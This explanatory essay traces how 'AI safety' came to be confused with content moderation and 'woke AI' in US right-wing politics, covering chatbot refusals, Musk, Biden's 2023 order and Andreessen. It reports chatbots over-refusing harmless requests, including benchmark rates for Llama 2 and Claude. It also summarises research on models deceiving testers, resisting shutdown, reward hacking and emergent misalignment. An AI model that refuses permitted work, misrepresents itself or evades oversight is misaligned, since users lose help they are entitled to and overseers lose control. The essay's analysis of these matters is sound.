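# How AI safety became confused with content moderation and "woke AI" in right-wing politics

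## What "AI safety" means, and how chatbots learn to refuse

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. In American politics, the phrase has referred to preventing at least three kinds of harm: catastrophes in which AI causes mass death or humans permanently lose control, discrimination by automated systems, and chatbots saying offensive things. From late 2022 on, parts of the American right began treating these efforts as a single left-wing project. Did that confusion make work on catastrophic risk a political target, or were there other causes?

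Part of the confusion is older than the politics. Groups with quite different fears came to share the word "safety", and chatbot companies then used one set of tools to address all of those fears.

### Three fields, one word

Worry about catastrophe is about as old as computing. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people (Wang 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky shaped the modern field by arguing that humans might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into a list of engineering problems, such as "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*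 (Roytburg and Miller 2025) traces this history and stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

The fear does not depend on malicious machines. AI researcher Sam Bowman's *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities* (2022), a newcomer's guide written about three months before ChatGPT came out, gives the toy example of a system that computes pi to ever higher precision. Taken far enough, the task would use up the sun's entire energy output, and a capable system pursuing it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Bowman put the consensus in his field at a more than 10% chance of global catastrophe, from risks that could become concrete within roughly 4 to 25 years.

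Researchers on algorithmic bias studied systems already in use. Many drew on critical theory and the social study of science as well as computer science, and they usually called their field AI ethics or responsible AI. Its best-known meeting is FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. These researchers worried about hiring software that marks down women and racial minorities, and automated welfare systems like those the political scientist Virginia Eubanks called a "digital poorhouse". In their view, such systems fail because they have absorbed an unjust society's records and habits, and a better-specified objective would not fix that.

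Social media companies began moderating content because they feared harm to users, lawsuits and bad press. They hired "trust and safety" staff to write rules on hate speech, harassment and self-harm, and engineers built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to enforce them. Some of these methods were later applied to chatbots. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), for instance, tests chatbot refusals with a design that Röttger had earlier used to check hate-speech detectors.

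People concerned with catastrophe and people concerned with bias saw their work as different. Bowman described the FAccT community as "overtly part of the political left and adversarial toward big tech", while his own side tried to avoid contentious politics and build coalitions. He gave a strategic reason for the difference. A law in one country can do a lot about discrimination there, but it cannot prevent a global catastrophe if a careless laboratory elsewhere carries on. Bowman warned that his insider's account would be biased, but it shows a field trying to stay out of partisan fights shortly before it was drawn into one. He also complained that "AI safety", the most common term for his field, was "extremely vague", and that many projects under that label had little to do with catastrophe.

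Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field, and that share rose to 90.7% when they removed the 400 best-connected authors. Only 9.5% of the papers used vocabulary from both fields. Keywords are a crude way to sort researchers, and "safety" in this count includes ordinary work on making systems reliable. But the split fits what each side said about the other. Ethics researchers complained that talk of extinction drew money and attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Safety researchers replied that a demand for "justice" gives engineers little to build.

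Policymakers blurred the distinction that the researchers had made. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which put discrimination under the heading of safe systems, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. An AI model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough that different communities can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. That looseness helps people build a coalition, but it also lets an opponent of any one member attack them all.

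### Should the word cover every harm?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Its main rival, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the term to work on catastrophic harms from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but still treat bias and privacy as marginal.

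They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, rather than studying how people use the term. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the accepted examples of AI safety research belong together and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

They point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods largely don't depend on the size of the harm. A technique for reading a model's internal computations works the same way whatever the danger. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms, as when AI undermines democratic processes so thoroughly that people permanently lose political power.

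Harding and Kirk-Giannini address harm reduction by comparing two imaginary research communities. The first funds projects and consults experts according to how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second automatically puts future catastrophes first, and so ignores some people who know how to prevent other harms. In response to the worry that the first community would neglect catastrophes, they argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first whenever it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it often would not. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that political discussions of AI safety should include experts on both catastrophic and other harms.

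The explanatory argument is good, at least for chatbots, but the practical one has a gap that matters in politics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety researchers assume the outcome they are trying to prevent is harmful. Nobody disputes this about an engineered pandemic, but Americans constantly dispute whether a joke about a politician or a statement about gender is harmful, and a definition that covers all harms brings those disputes into the field. The practical argument compares research communities but leaves out voters. If the broad label made half the electorate suspicious of pandemic prevention, it would fail the philosophers' own test of reducing harm. Whether it had that effect is a question of fact, and by 2024 people in the field were openly arguing over who had blurred the term.

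### How two requests can end in the same refusal

The way chatbots are engineered made it easy to confuse AI safety with content moderation. One person might ask a chatbot for help making a biological weapon, and another might ask for a poem praising one party's presidential candidate.

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict the next piece of text from a huge amount of writing. At this stage it has no rules about what to refuse, and it will continue a passage about pathogens or a political poem in whatever way the training text makes likely. Developers can filter dangerous biology out of that text beforehand, which leaves the model less able to help someone make a biological weapon. They can't handle political poems the same way, because a model trained on no text about politics would be of little use.

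Next, developers train the model on sample conversations, and then on preferences. In preference training, a person or another model compares possible answers to a request, and the developers adjust the chatbot to give more of the preferred kind. The method is popular because people find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one. Almost any rater will prefer a refusal to help with the weapon. With the poem, much depends on the raters and their instructions. If they tend to mark down verses about one candidate and let verses about the other pass, the model can pick up the difference without anyone having written it down as a rule. (Researchers have ways to test for such a slant, with mixed results.)

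Companies do write down many rules for raters and models to apply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the policy behind ChatGPT, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, which no customer can switch off, mostly forbid conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm or break the law. They prohibit any help with biological weapons. The next level consists of rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone is enough to override.

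The poem falls under much weaker rules. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, reports that in the 2025 edition "assume an objective point of view" is a default that users can override, and "no topic is off limits" is a guideline that applies within outer limits. A user who plainly asks for a partisan poem should therefore get one, unless it is part of an effort to manipulate a targeted group of voters, which a stricter rule forbids. OpenAI has put rules about weapons and rules about how the model should discuss politics in the same document since the first edition, in 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first edition included a ban on hazardous information, along with defaults to discourage hate and not to try to change anyone's mind. By 2025 the document also listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational damage as a goal, next to preventing serious harm.

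The outcome can also change with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually cannot see. A company that sells a homework helper might use one to keep the model off politics, and the model would then refuse to write the poem because of a business the user may never have heard of. Röttger and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of their harmless test questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it. Meta's researchers dropped the prompt after criticism. With no system prompt, a small model from the French company Mistral refused almost no requests, even the most dangerous ones. Adding a "guardrail" prompt raised its full refusals of harmless questions from 0.8% to 9.6%.

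Finally, a company can put separate filters, called classifiers, around the model to check requests or answers and step in when something looks dangerous. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review, explains that Fable is Mythos with classifiers added. When a classifier on Fable catches a request about biology or hacking, a less capable Claude model takes over. It would catch the weapon request but not the poem, which has nothing to do with either subject.

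So the two requests can fail at different points and for unrelated reasons, but the user may see the same sentence. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Newer models do not always explain more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2,223 refusals by Claude models according to the reason given, and 99.8% fell into one category, a general appeal to safety policy. Every question in that study was about biology, so the researchers could guess the concern. Someone who got a similar reply to a question about a politician would have to guess the motive, and in a polarised country many people would assume it was political.

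Companies can reduce the guesswork by disclosing when and why a safeguard applies. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping to develop the most advanced AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar protections. At first users could not see when the safeguard was active. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic soon reversed this, so that the switch to a weaker model would be visible and developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

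### Refusing the harmless

Over-refusal is when a chatbot declines harmless requests. It matters politically because it is the part of safety work that ordinary users run into most, and it often looks ridiculous.

Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, along with 200 dangerous ones. The harmless ones included where to buy a can of coke, how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and why white grapes should not have kids. Three of the researchers read the answers and sorted them into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, sometimes declining to endorse killing time at an airport before suggesting ways to do it. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. The researchers attributed the refusals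 to models being too sensitive to particular words. A model that reacts to "kill" or to the name of an ethnic group, regardless of what the person wants, will make the same kind of mistake about violence and about prejudice.

A high refusal rate does not mean that a model is safe. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models, many of them small or a few generations old. It estimated how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, and the model with the highest rate still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of harmful requests. Some of the mistaken refusals could easily annoy conservatives. For example, a version of Llama 3 declined to help create a debate website focused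 on freedom of speech. But the same model also refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory, and that refusal doesn't clearly favour any political side.

By 2026 the worst over-refusal had moved to biology, at least for some companies. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, or one from a toxin or a pathogen under the tightest controls. The 19 models tested refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless versions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused 3.0%.

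The gap between a model's refusal rates for the riskiest requests and for harmless ones is a better measure than its raw refusal rate. Grok had the largest gap, 0.787, and refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests. Claude Opus's gap shrank from 0.671 in version 4.5 to 0.234 in version 4.7, because its refusals of harmless requests more than doubled while its refusals of the riskiest were already at 100%. These results call for some caution because the researchers work for a company that applies AI to biology, so they have an interest in fewer refusals. Even their riskiest requests came with a legitimate research purpose, so it is debatable whether a model should refuse them.

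Anthropic's June 2026 report on its Claude models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found very low over-refusal on requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article from the same month, reports that outside testers at Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions they put to Fable 5. Anthropic loosened the filters on these subjects somewhat in September, and its report on Fable 5.1 says they will continue to block some harmless uses. If these results are representative, a user whom Claude refused in 2026 was more likely to have hit a safeguard against weapons or hacking than a rule about social topics, whereas the reverse was probably true in ChatGPT's first year.

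### Work that never reaches the chat window

Much catastrophic-risk research doesn't involve refusals. When researchers test a model for dangerous capabilities, they want to know the most it can do, and refusals interfere with the measurement. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 has chapters on whether the model can design RNA sequences, whether it could carry out AI research on its own, and how its own conduct might lead to serious harm. A later chapter, "Safeguards and harmlessness", covers harmful requests, suicide, political even-handedness and social bias. The capability tests don't set rules about what anyone may say, but they do affect what users see. Anthropic widened the margin on Fable 5.1's filters because the model had become better at hacking.

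Research on deception is even further from content moderation. Bowman's guide describes how a sufficiently capable system could look harmless during testing because it recognized that it could not yet achieve its goals. Its good answers would then be weak evidence that it was safe. This is one reason researchers try to trace how a model turns an input into an output, instead of relying on its replies. Other researchers work on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In one method, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against a second system, and a person judges which argued better. To test such methods, researchers can pick a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert, and have the expert grade the result.

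## ChatGPT's refusals and Biden's AI order, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Elon Musk, who had co-founded the company and left its board in 2018, told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the chatbot was "scary good". He also complained that the news media neglected it because it was "not a far left cause", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). But on December 16 he tweeted that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie" was "deadly", as Prakash reported in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (2023). By February many conservatives were calling ChatGPT "woke", their mocking word for progressive views on race and gender.

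### Poems, fossil fuels and a bomb

Nate Hochman, a staff writer at the conservative magazine National Review, did much to spread the charge in January with *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. He asked ChatGPT for a story in which Donald Trump beats Joe Biden in 2020, and it refused under the banner "False Election Narrative Prohibited", but it wrote one in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump. It also refused to write about Biden being corrupt but agreed to write about Trump being corrupt. Hochman said that some of the right-wing ideas he tried were wrong, and that he was objecting to a double standard. The two election requests are his best evidence because both are for obvious fiction and differ in little except which party wins. His failed request for a story about harmful side effects of the coronavirus vaccine is weaker evidence because he had no left-wing request to compare it with.

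A tweet posted on February 1 made a similar comparison and was viewed 29 million times, Albergotti reported in *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump* (2023). ChatGPT had declined to write a poem about Trump's positive attributes but had written one about Biden's. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* described a similar test with the same result. The chatbot said it had no "personal opinions or political bias" and offered an objective poem about Trump's legacy, then praised Biden as "a leader with a heart of gold".

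Fox also confirmed an example from Alex Epstein, a writer who defends fossil fuels. Epstein had asked ChatGPT for a ten-paragraph argument that using more fossil fuels would increase human happiness. ChatGPT refused because the request went "against the global efforts to mitigate the impacts of climate change", and proposed an argument for renewable energy instead. The Daily Mail had reported that ChatGPT defined a woman in terms of gender identity, but when Fox asked, the answer began with "an adult human female". One screenshot is weak evidence of a fixed policy because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different tries.

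Another example came on February 5 from Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Villarreal (2023), in *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'*, quotes ChatGPT's answer to his scenario: "It is never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur". Goforth, in *People are mad ChatGPT isn’t falling for their absurd hypotheticals*, describes a detailed version of the scenario. A person is alone with a nuclear bomb that will kill millions, and can disarm it only by saying a racial slur aloud. Nobody will hear the slur, and there is no time to evacuate anyone. ChatGPT still judged the slur to be wrong. In one version it suggested looking for another way to disarm the bomb, even if that seemed unlikely to work. Musk replied "Concerning" on Twitter.

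Few people of any politics would defend the chatbot's answer, but the story grew as people retold it. The chatbot had been asked what a person may do when millions of lives were at stake. In the retelling, its answer became a prediction about how an AI would act. By late February, The Washington Post was describing a chatbot that said it would let a bomb wipe out humanity, a description Flux (2023) quotes in a hostile commentary.

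### What OpenAI admitted

Albergotti pointed out that conservatives were accusing OpenAI's staff both of writing rules against certain questions and of slanting the answers ChatGPT did give. OpenAI employees told him they had noticed a whole class of questions that ChatGPT refused but should have answered. They could not explain its refusal about Trump, and said they had never made a rule against discussing him. Albergotti guessed that people rating the model's answers had marked down anything incendiary, and that the model may have learned to avoid Trump because so much of the writing about him online is incendiary. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator, was unconvinced and thought some of the chatbot's disclaimers looked "hard coded".

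OpenAI's employees had a motive to deny bias, but on February 16 the company released part of its guidelines for raters, which outsiders could check. It published them with an explanation, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). Raters received broad categories rather than detailed instructions for every question, and the model generalised from their ratings. OpenAI compared the process to training a dog. It said it had told raters not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". It also admitted that ChatGPT wrongly refused some requests and wrongly answered others. It promised clearer instructions about controversial figures, and said it was working on publishing demographic information about the raters, whose backgrounds might be another source of bias.

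Kopytoff notes in *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023) that OpenAI's guidelines, which dated from July 2022 and were updated in December, allowed ChatGPT to provide "an argument for using more fossil fuels". They prohibited it from arguing in its own voice for things like genocide or terrorist attacks. The refusal Epstein received therefore went against OpenAI's written policy, which is fairly good evidence that the company had not set out to silence him.

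A lopsided answer from ChatGPT is still a problem for the user even if OpenAI didn't intend it. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a complaint that didn't depend on bad intentions. In USA Today's *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), he agreed that no AI system can be politically neutral but argued that OpenAI had "overcorrected". The company was trying to avoid a repeat of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had started posting racial slurs on Twitter in 2016. Denton worried about what would happen if people used chatbots instead of Google and Wikipedia to look things up.

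How much OpenAI conceded is debatable. It wrote that many concerns about "politically biased, offensive, or otherwise objectionable" answers were valid, and Flux objected that The Washington Post had quoted only the part about political bias. The company never specifically admitted to a bias against conservatives. But a contributor to the conservative publication The American Mind (2023), who called himself a friendly critic of the right, described an early left-leaning slant as "almost uncontroversially true". He also thought the word "woke" was too subjective to explain anything.

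OpenAI's website files the February post under "Safety". The post opens with the company's mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A reader looking for an explanation of the Trump poem found the word "safety" applied to both the poem and the control of machines more capable than people.

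### A label for two kinds of complaint

Journalists on the left made the same connection. In January, Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’* mocked Hochman for ignoring the documented bias against minorities that, it said, had "given rise to the field of AI safety". This is historically wrong, because the people who built that field were mostly worried about losing control of AI. But Hochman quoted the sentence without disputing it in his National Review reply (2023). His readers therefore saw one of their opponents describe AI safety as protecting minorities from bias, work that involved "blocking some outputs".

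Hochman also made an argument in his reply that was more serious than his screenshots. ChatGPT had stated flatly that transgender women are women, and he cited a Pew poll from May 2022 in which 60% of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017. He argued that if AI systems must reflect somebody's values, the public should debate which ones rather than leave the decision to a few companies. A majority can be mistaken, but the polling is still a good reason for a chatbot to describe both views, and under OpenAI's guidelines, it was already supposed to do roughly that on "culture war" topics.

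Christopher Rufo, an activist who had led conservative campaigns against critical race theory, an academic approach to racism, extended the complaint to the federal government. On February 16, the day of OpenAI's reply, President Biden signed an order on racial equity that told federal agencies to use AI in ways that advanced equity and to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Rufo told his half-million Twitter followers that this was "a special mandate for woke AI", according to the Washington Post article that Flux quotes. He was putting algorithmic bias and content moderation under one label, though the order applied to agencies' own systems, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits, and had nothing to do with ChatGPT's poems.

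Flux saw this as deliberate. In 2021 Rufo had openly described his plan to make "critical race theory" toxic by putting a range of unpopular ideas "under that brand category". That gives Flux's view some support, but it concerned a different campaign, and Rufo's complaint about AI, as the Post reported it, did not mention catastrophic risk.

On January 3, before Hochman's first post, *ChatGPT, Safety in Artificial Intelligence, and Elon Musk* (Bernard, 2023) had already distinguished the control of superintelligent machines from work on bias and from content moderation. Bernard suspected that Musk cared about the control problem and had little patience with the other two.

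### Musk's argument

Musk understood that AI safety and content moderation were separate subjects, but he deliberately combined them by arguing that political restrictions on chatbots made a catastrophe more likely. In 2017 he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (Fortune, 2023), and he had recommended Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence before that. After buying Twitter in 2022, he cut many of the people who oversaw content moderation there.

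In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About two weeks earlier he had incorporated a company, X.AI. In April he told the Fox host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and that this "might be the best path to safety". His reason was that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, who are an interesting part of it (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*).

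He gave a longer version in July, when he launched the company as xAI in a public audio discussion. From the transcript on Readwise, his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train chatbots to give politically correct answers instead of saying what they "really" take to be true.
2. This amounts to training them to lie.
3. An AI that has learned to lie, or has orders that it can't carry out honestly, may go on to do terrible things.
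4. If that AI is far more intelligent than humans, the result could be the end of humanity.

Safety researchers commonly accept something like the last step. The earlier ones are shakier.

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a progressive essay or a conservative one, depending on which it is given, so it has no settled political opinion for later training to suppress. Musk implied otherwise when he spoke of an AI not being allowed to say what it "actually thinks is true". In the best-documented complaints, ChatGPT refused to write a poem, refused to write an argument, and gave a silly answer to a moral question. The one falsehood among them was about the chatbot itself rather than politics: it told users that it was neutral and then praised Biden. Training had produced a misleading explanation, which supports a modest version of Musk's worry. For matters of opinion,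 he proposed that an AI should set out in a single answer what follows from each of the competing beliefs, which is close to what OpenAI had told its raters.

Musk's evidence for the third step was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he told the story, HAL's makers ordered it to take the crew to a monolith without telling them about it, so HAL decided to kill them and deliver the bodies. The story is fiction, and it concerns conflicting orders, which are a problem whether or not they involve politics.

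Better evidence came with *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without telling them. The model then began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So training a model in one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in other areas, and deceiving the user seems to matter. Musk was right that this was worth worrying about. But sabotaging someone's code is very different from refusing to praise a politician, and the experiment doesn't show that political caution spreads in the same way.

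Musk also gave a more vivid version, which AM 920 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning* summarises. If an AI ranks misgendering as worse than nuclear war, it might decide to kill everyone, because that is the only certain way to stop misgendering. The argument has the same structure as Bowman's example of a machine that uses up the sun to calculate pi. It turns a rule about the AI's own speech into a goal for the whole world. A system with the goal of *minimising* slurs everywhere might have a reason to set off a bomb. A rule against saying slurs gives a system no such reason, though the system would fail in Sibarium's scenario, where one word saves millions. The refusals that people complained about in 2023 look like stupid applications of this harmless kind of rule.

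Musk argued that programming morality into an AI is dangerous because a small change could flip the AI into its opposite. He called this the "Waluigi problem", after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games. Physics has no such opposite, he said, so an AI devoted to truth could not flip. He added that a curious AI would want to keep humanity because it is much more interesting than Mars.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a blog post by someone who shared Musk's fear of superintelligence, answered that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might keep half of humanity miserable as a control group, or find it more efficient to scan people and run simulations of them. The post also argued that nobody knew how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but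 many different goals could produce that behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour later. In response to the Waluigi concern, the post noted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against praising Hitler without turning it into a Nazi, and that if such flips did happen, curiosity could flip as well. The post did agree with Musk that building a particular culture's morality into an AI "feels creepy".

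Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, have made a similar concession. In "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that companies work hard on "AI brand safety" and that this can bias a chatbot's answers. But they reject the connection Musk drew, even though they have good reason to welcome a famous ally. They hold that how bland a company makes its chatbot has "little bearing" on what a superintelligence would eventually pursue. They also point out that xAI's chatbot, Grok, went badly wrong after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

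Musk's argument never implied that catastrophic risk was a left-wing hoax. He told Carlson that he was a "big fan" of regulating AI, and in July he said that the industry needed a referee. Carlson called AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but the "deeper problem" he took from the interview was that it would control people's understanding of reality, perhaps by lying "for political effect". Viewers could come away believing that AI was enormously dangerous, mainly because of progressive programmers.

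### One order for every harm

The Biden administration addressed catastrophic risks and discrimination in the same order. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, covered safety, competition, jobs, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. One sentence in its opening section warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, harm workers, stifle competition and endanger national security.

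The order's provisions on catastrophic risk were narrow. They used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report to the government if they were training, or planning to train, certain very powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set a different threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A single top-end chip of the time, running nonstop at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth as many operations.

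These companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order mentioned tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It defined the models that worried the administration to include those that might escape human control through deception. The order did not require companies to get a licence, and its reporting section set no rules about what a chatbot could say about Trump or any other subject.

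Section 7 of Biden's order, titled "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights", required the attorney general to report on AI in the criminal justice system, including its use in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. It also directed other departments to address discrimination in public benefits, in hiring by federal contractors, and in housing, where landlords use software to screen tenants. The order's reporting duties for AI companies were in a different section and did not depend on this one.

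The two subjects did overlap in places. The order defined "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as a way to find flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as potential misuse. It also called for recommendations to federal agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. That resembles content moderation, but the recommendations concerned the government's own use of such systems.

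There is a reasonable case for writing the order this way. A president directs the whole government, and AI was already affecting many parts of it. Anyone who accepts the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend would expect bias and bioweapons in one plan. But a conservative who had heard about a "mandate for woke AI" in February could open the October document and find "advancing equity and civil rights" among its guiding principles, alongside a new power to demand information from AI companies. That reader might understandably have suspected that the government would eventually use this power to promote equity goals. The text of the reporting rules gives little support for this, but few voters read the definitions section of an executive order. Combining the subjects also let a later president revoke both with one signature, as Trump did in January 2025.

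### Harris redefines "existential"

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park the same day, with much of the agenda devoted to the most advanced models. Harris acknowledged that AI might help people create biological weapons or launch huge cyberattacks. She said that people called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they were profound and demanded global action.

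Then she turned to harms that were already happening and that, "to many people, also feel existential". Her examples were an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a family whose young father is sent to prison because of biased facial recognition, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a democracy in which people can't tell fact from fiction because of AI-generated disinformation. She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

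Harris's plea for attention to people already suffering is hard to fault. A wrongful imprisonment is a disaster for the prisoner whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence. But in the study of catastrophic risk, "existential" refers to the survival or permanent future of humanity, while Harris used it to describe how much was at stake for whoever was harmed. By her definition almost any serious injustice is existential, and people can no longer use the word to single out dangers that would leave no survivors to correct the mistake. Her example of disinformation also raised the subject on which conservatives most distrusted technology companies. Hochman had complained in January that ChatGPT was adopting the platforms' crackdowns on "misinformation".

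In the same speech Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, or AISI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has no general power to punish companies. The Commerce Department said that AISI would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models, and would develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content. According to the White House's summary, it would also give regulators technical guidance on subjects including watermarking and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The institute would specialize in dangerous capabilities, but from the start it also had a role in disputes about fairness and about what is real online. The Trump administration removed "safety" from its name in June 2025.

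### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Some of the strongest hostility to AI safety in 2023 came from people who objected to restraints on technology in general. Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, had warned in February about "censorship pressure" on AI. On October 16, two weeks before Biden signed his order, he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It lists enemies, which he described as bad ideas rather than bad people. He wrote that society had endured a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, under names that included existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, and trust and safety.

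Marc Andreessen had put catastrophic risk and content moderation on one list, but he knew they were different. His June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" treated the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will produce hate speech and misinformation as separate risks. He noted that people with the original fear were annoyed that others had taken over their vocabulary, and that some now called their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". He rejected both fears. He expected demands to censor AI to keep growing, as he believed they had on social media, until a small group imposed its morality on everyone's AI. He thought the fear of extinction was a category error because, in his view, AI is mathematics and computer code, and isn't alive and doesn't want anything.

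The argument about speech is somewhat persuasive, and he could cite the refusals of early 2023 as examples. The argument about extinction is weaker, because a machine can be dangerous without being alive. Bowman's pi-calculating machine, for example, becomes dangerous just by pursuing a task competently.

Andreessen's better argument is that if AI can cure diseases, delaying it will let people die. In the manifesto he called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". Anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is negligible should take this argument very seriously. But people who put the chance at 10%, as many of Bowman's colleagues did, would accept a good deal of delay to reduce it, because extinction would also prevent every future cure. The disagreement is mainly about how likely a catastrophe is, and it would remain even if every chatbot treated Republicans fairly. Andreessen also had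 a financial stake in the answer, though he accused companies that asked for regulation of having one too.

He named several "patron saints" of techno-optimism, including the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos, who had helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement behind much of the early funding for catastrophic-risk research. E/acc's founders claimed that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture and use more energy, that civilisation does this through intelligence and markets, and that people should therefore speed the process up. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and then founded an AI hardware company.

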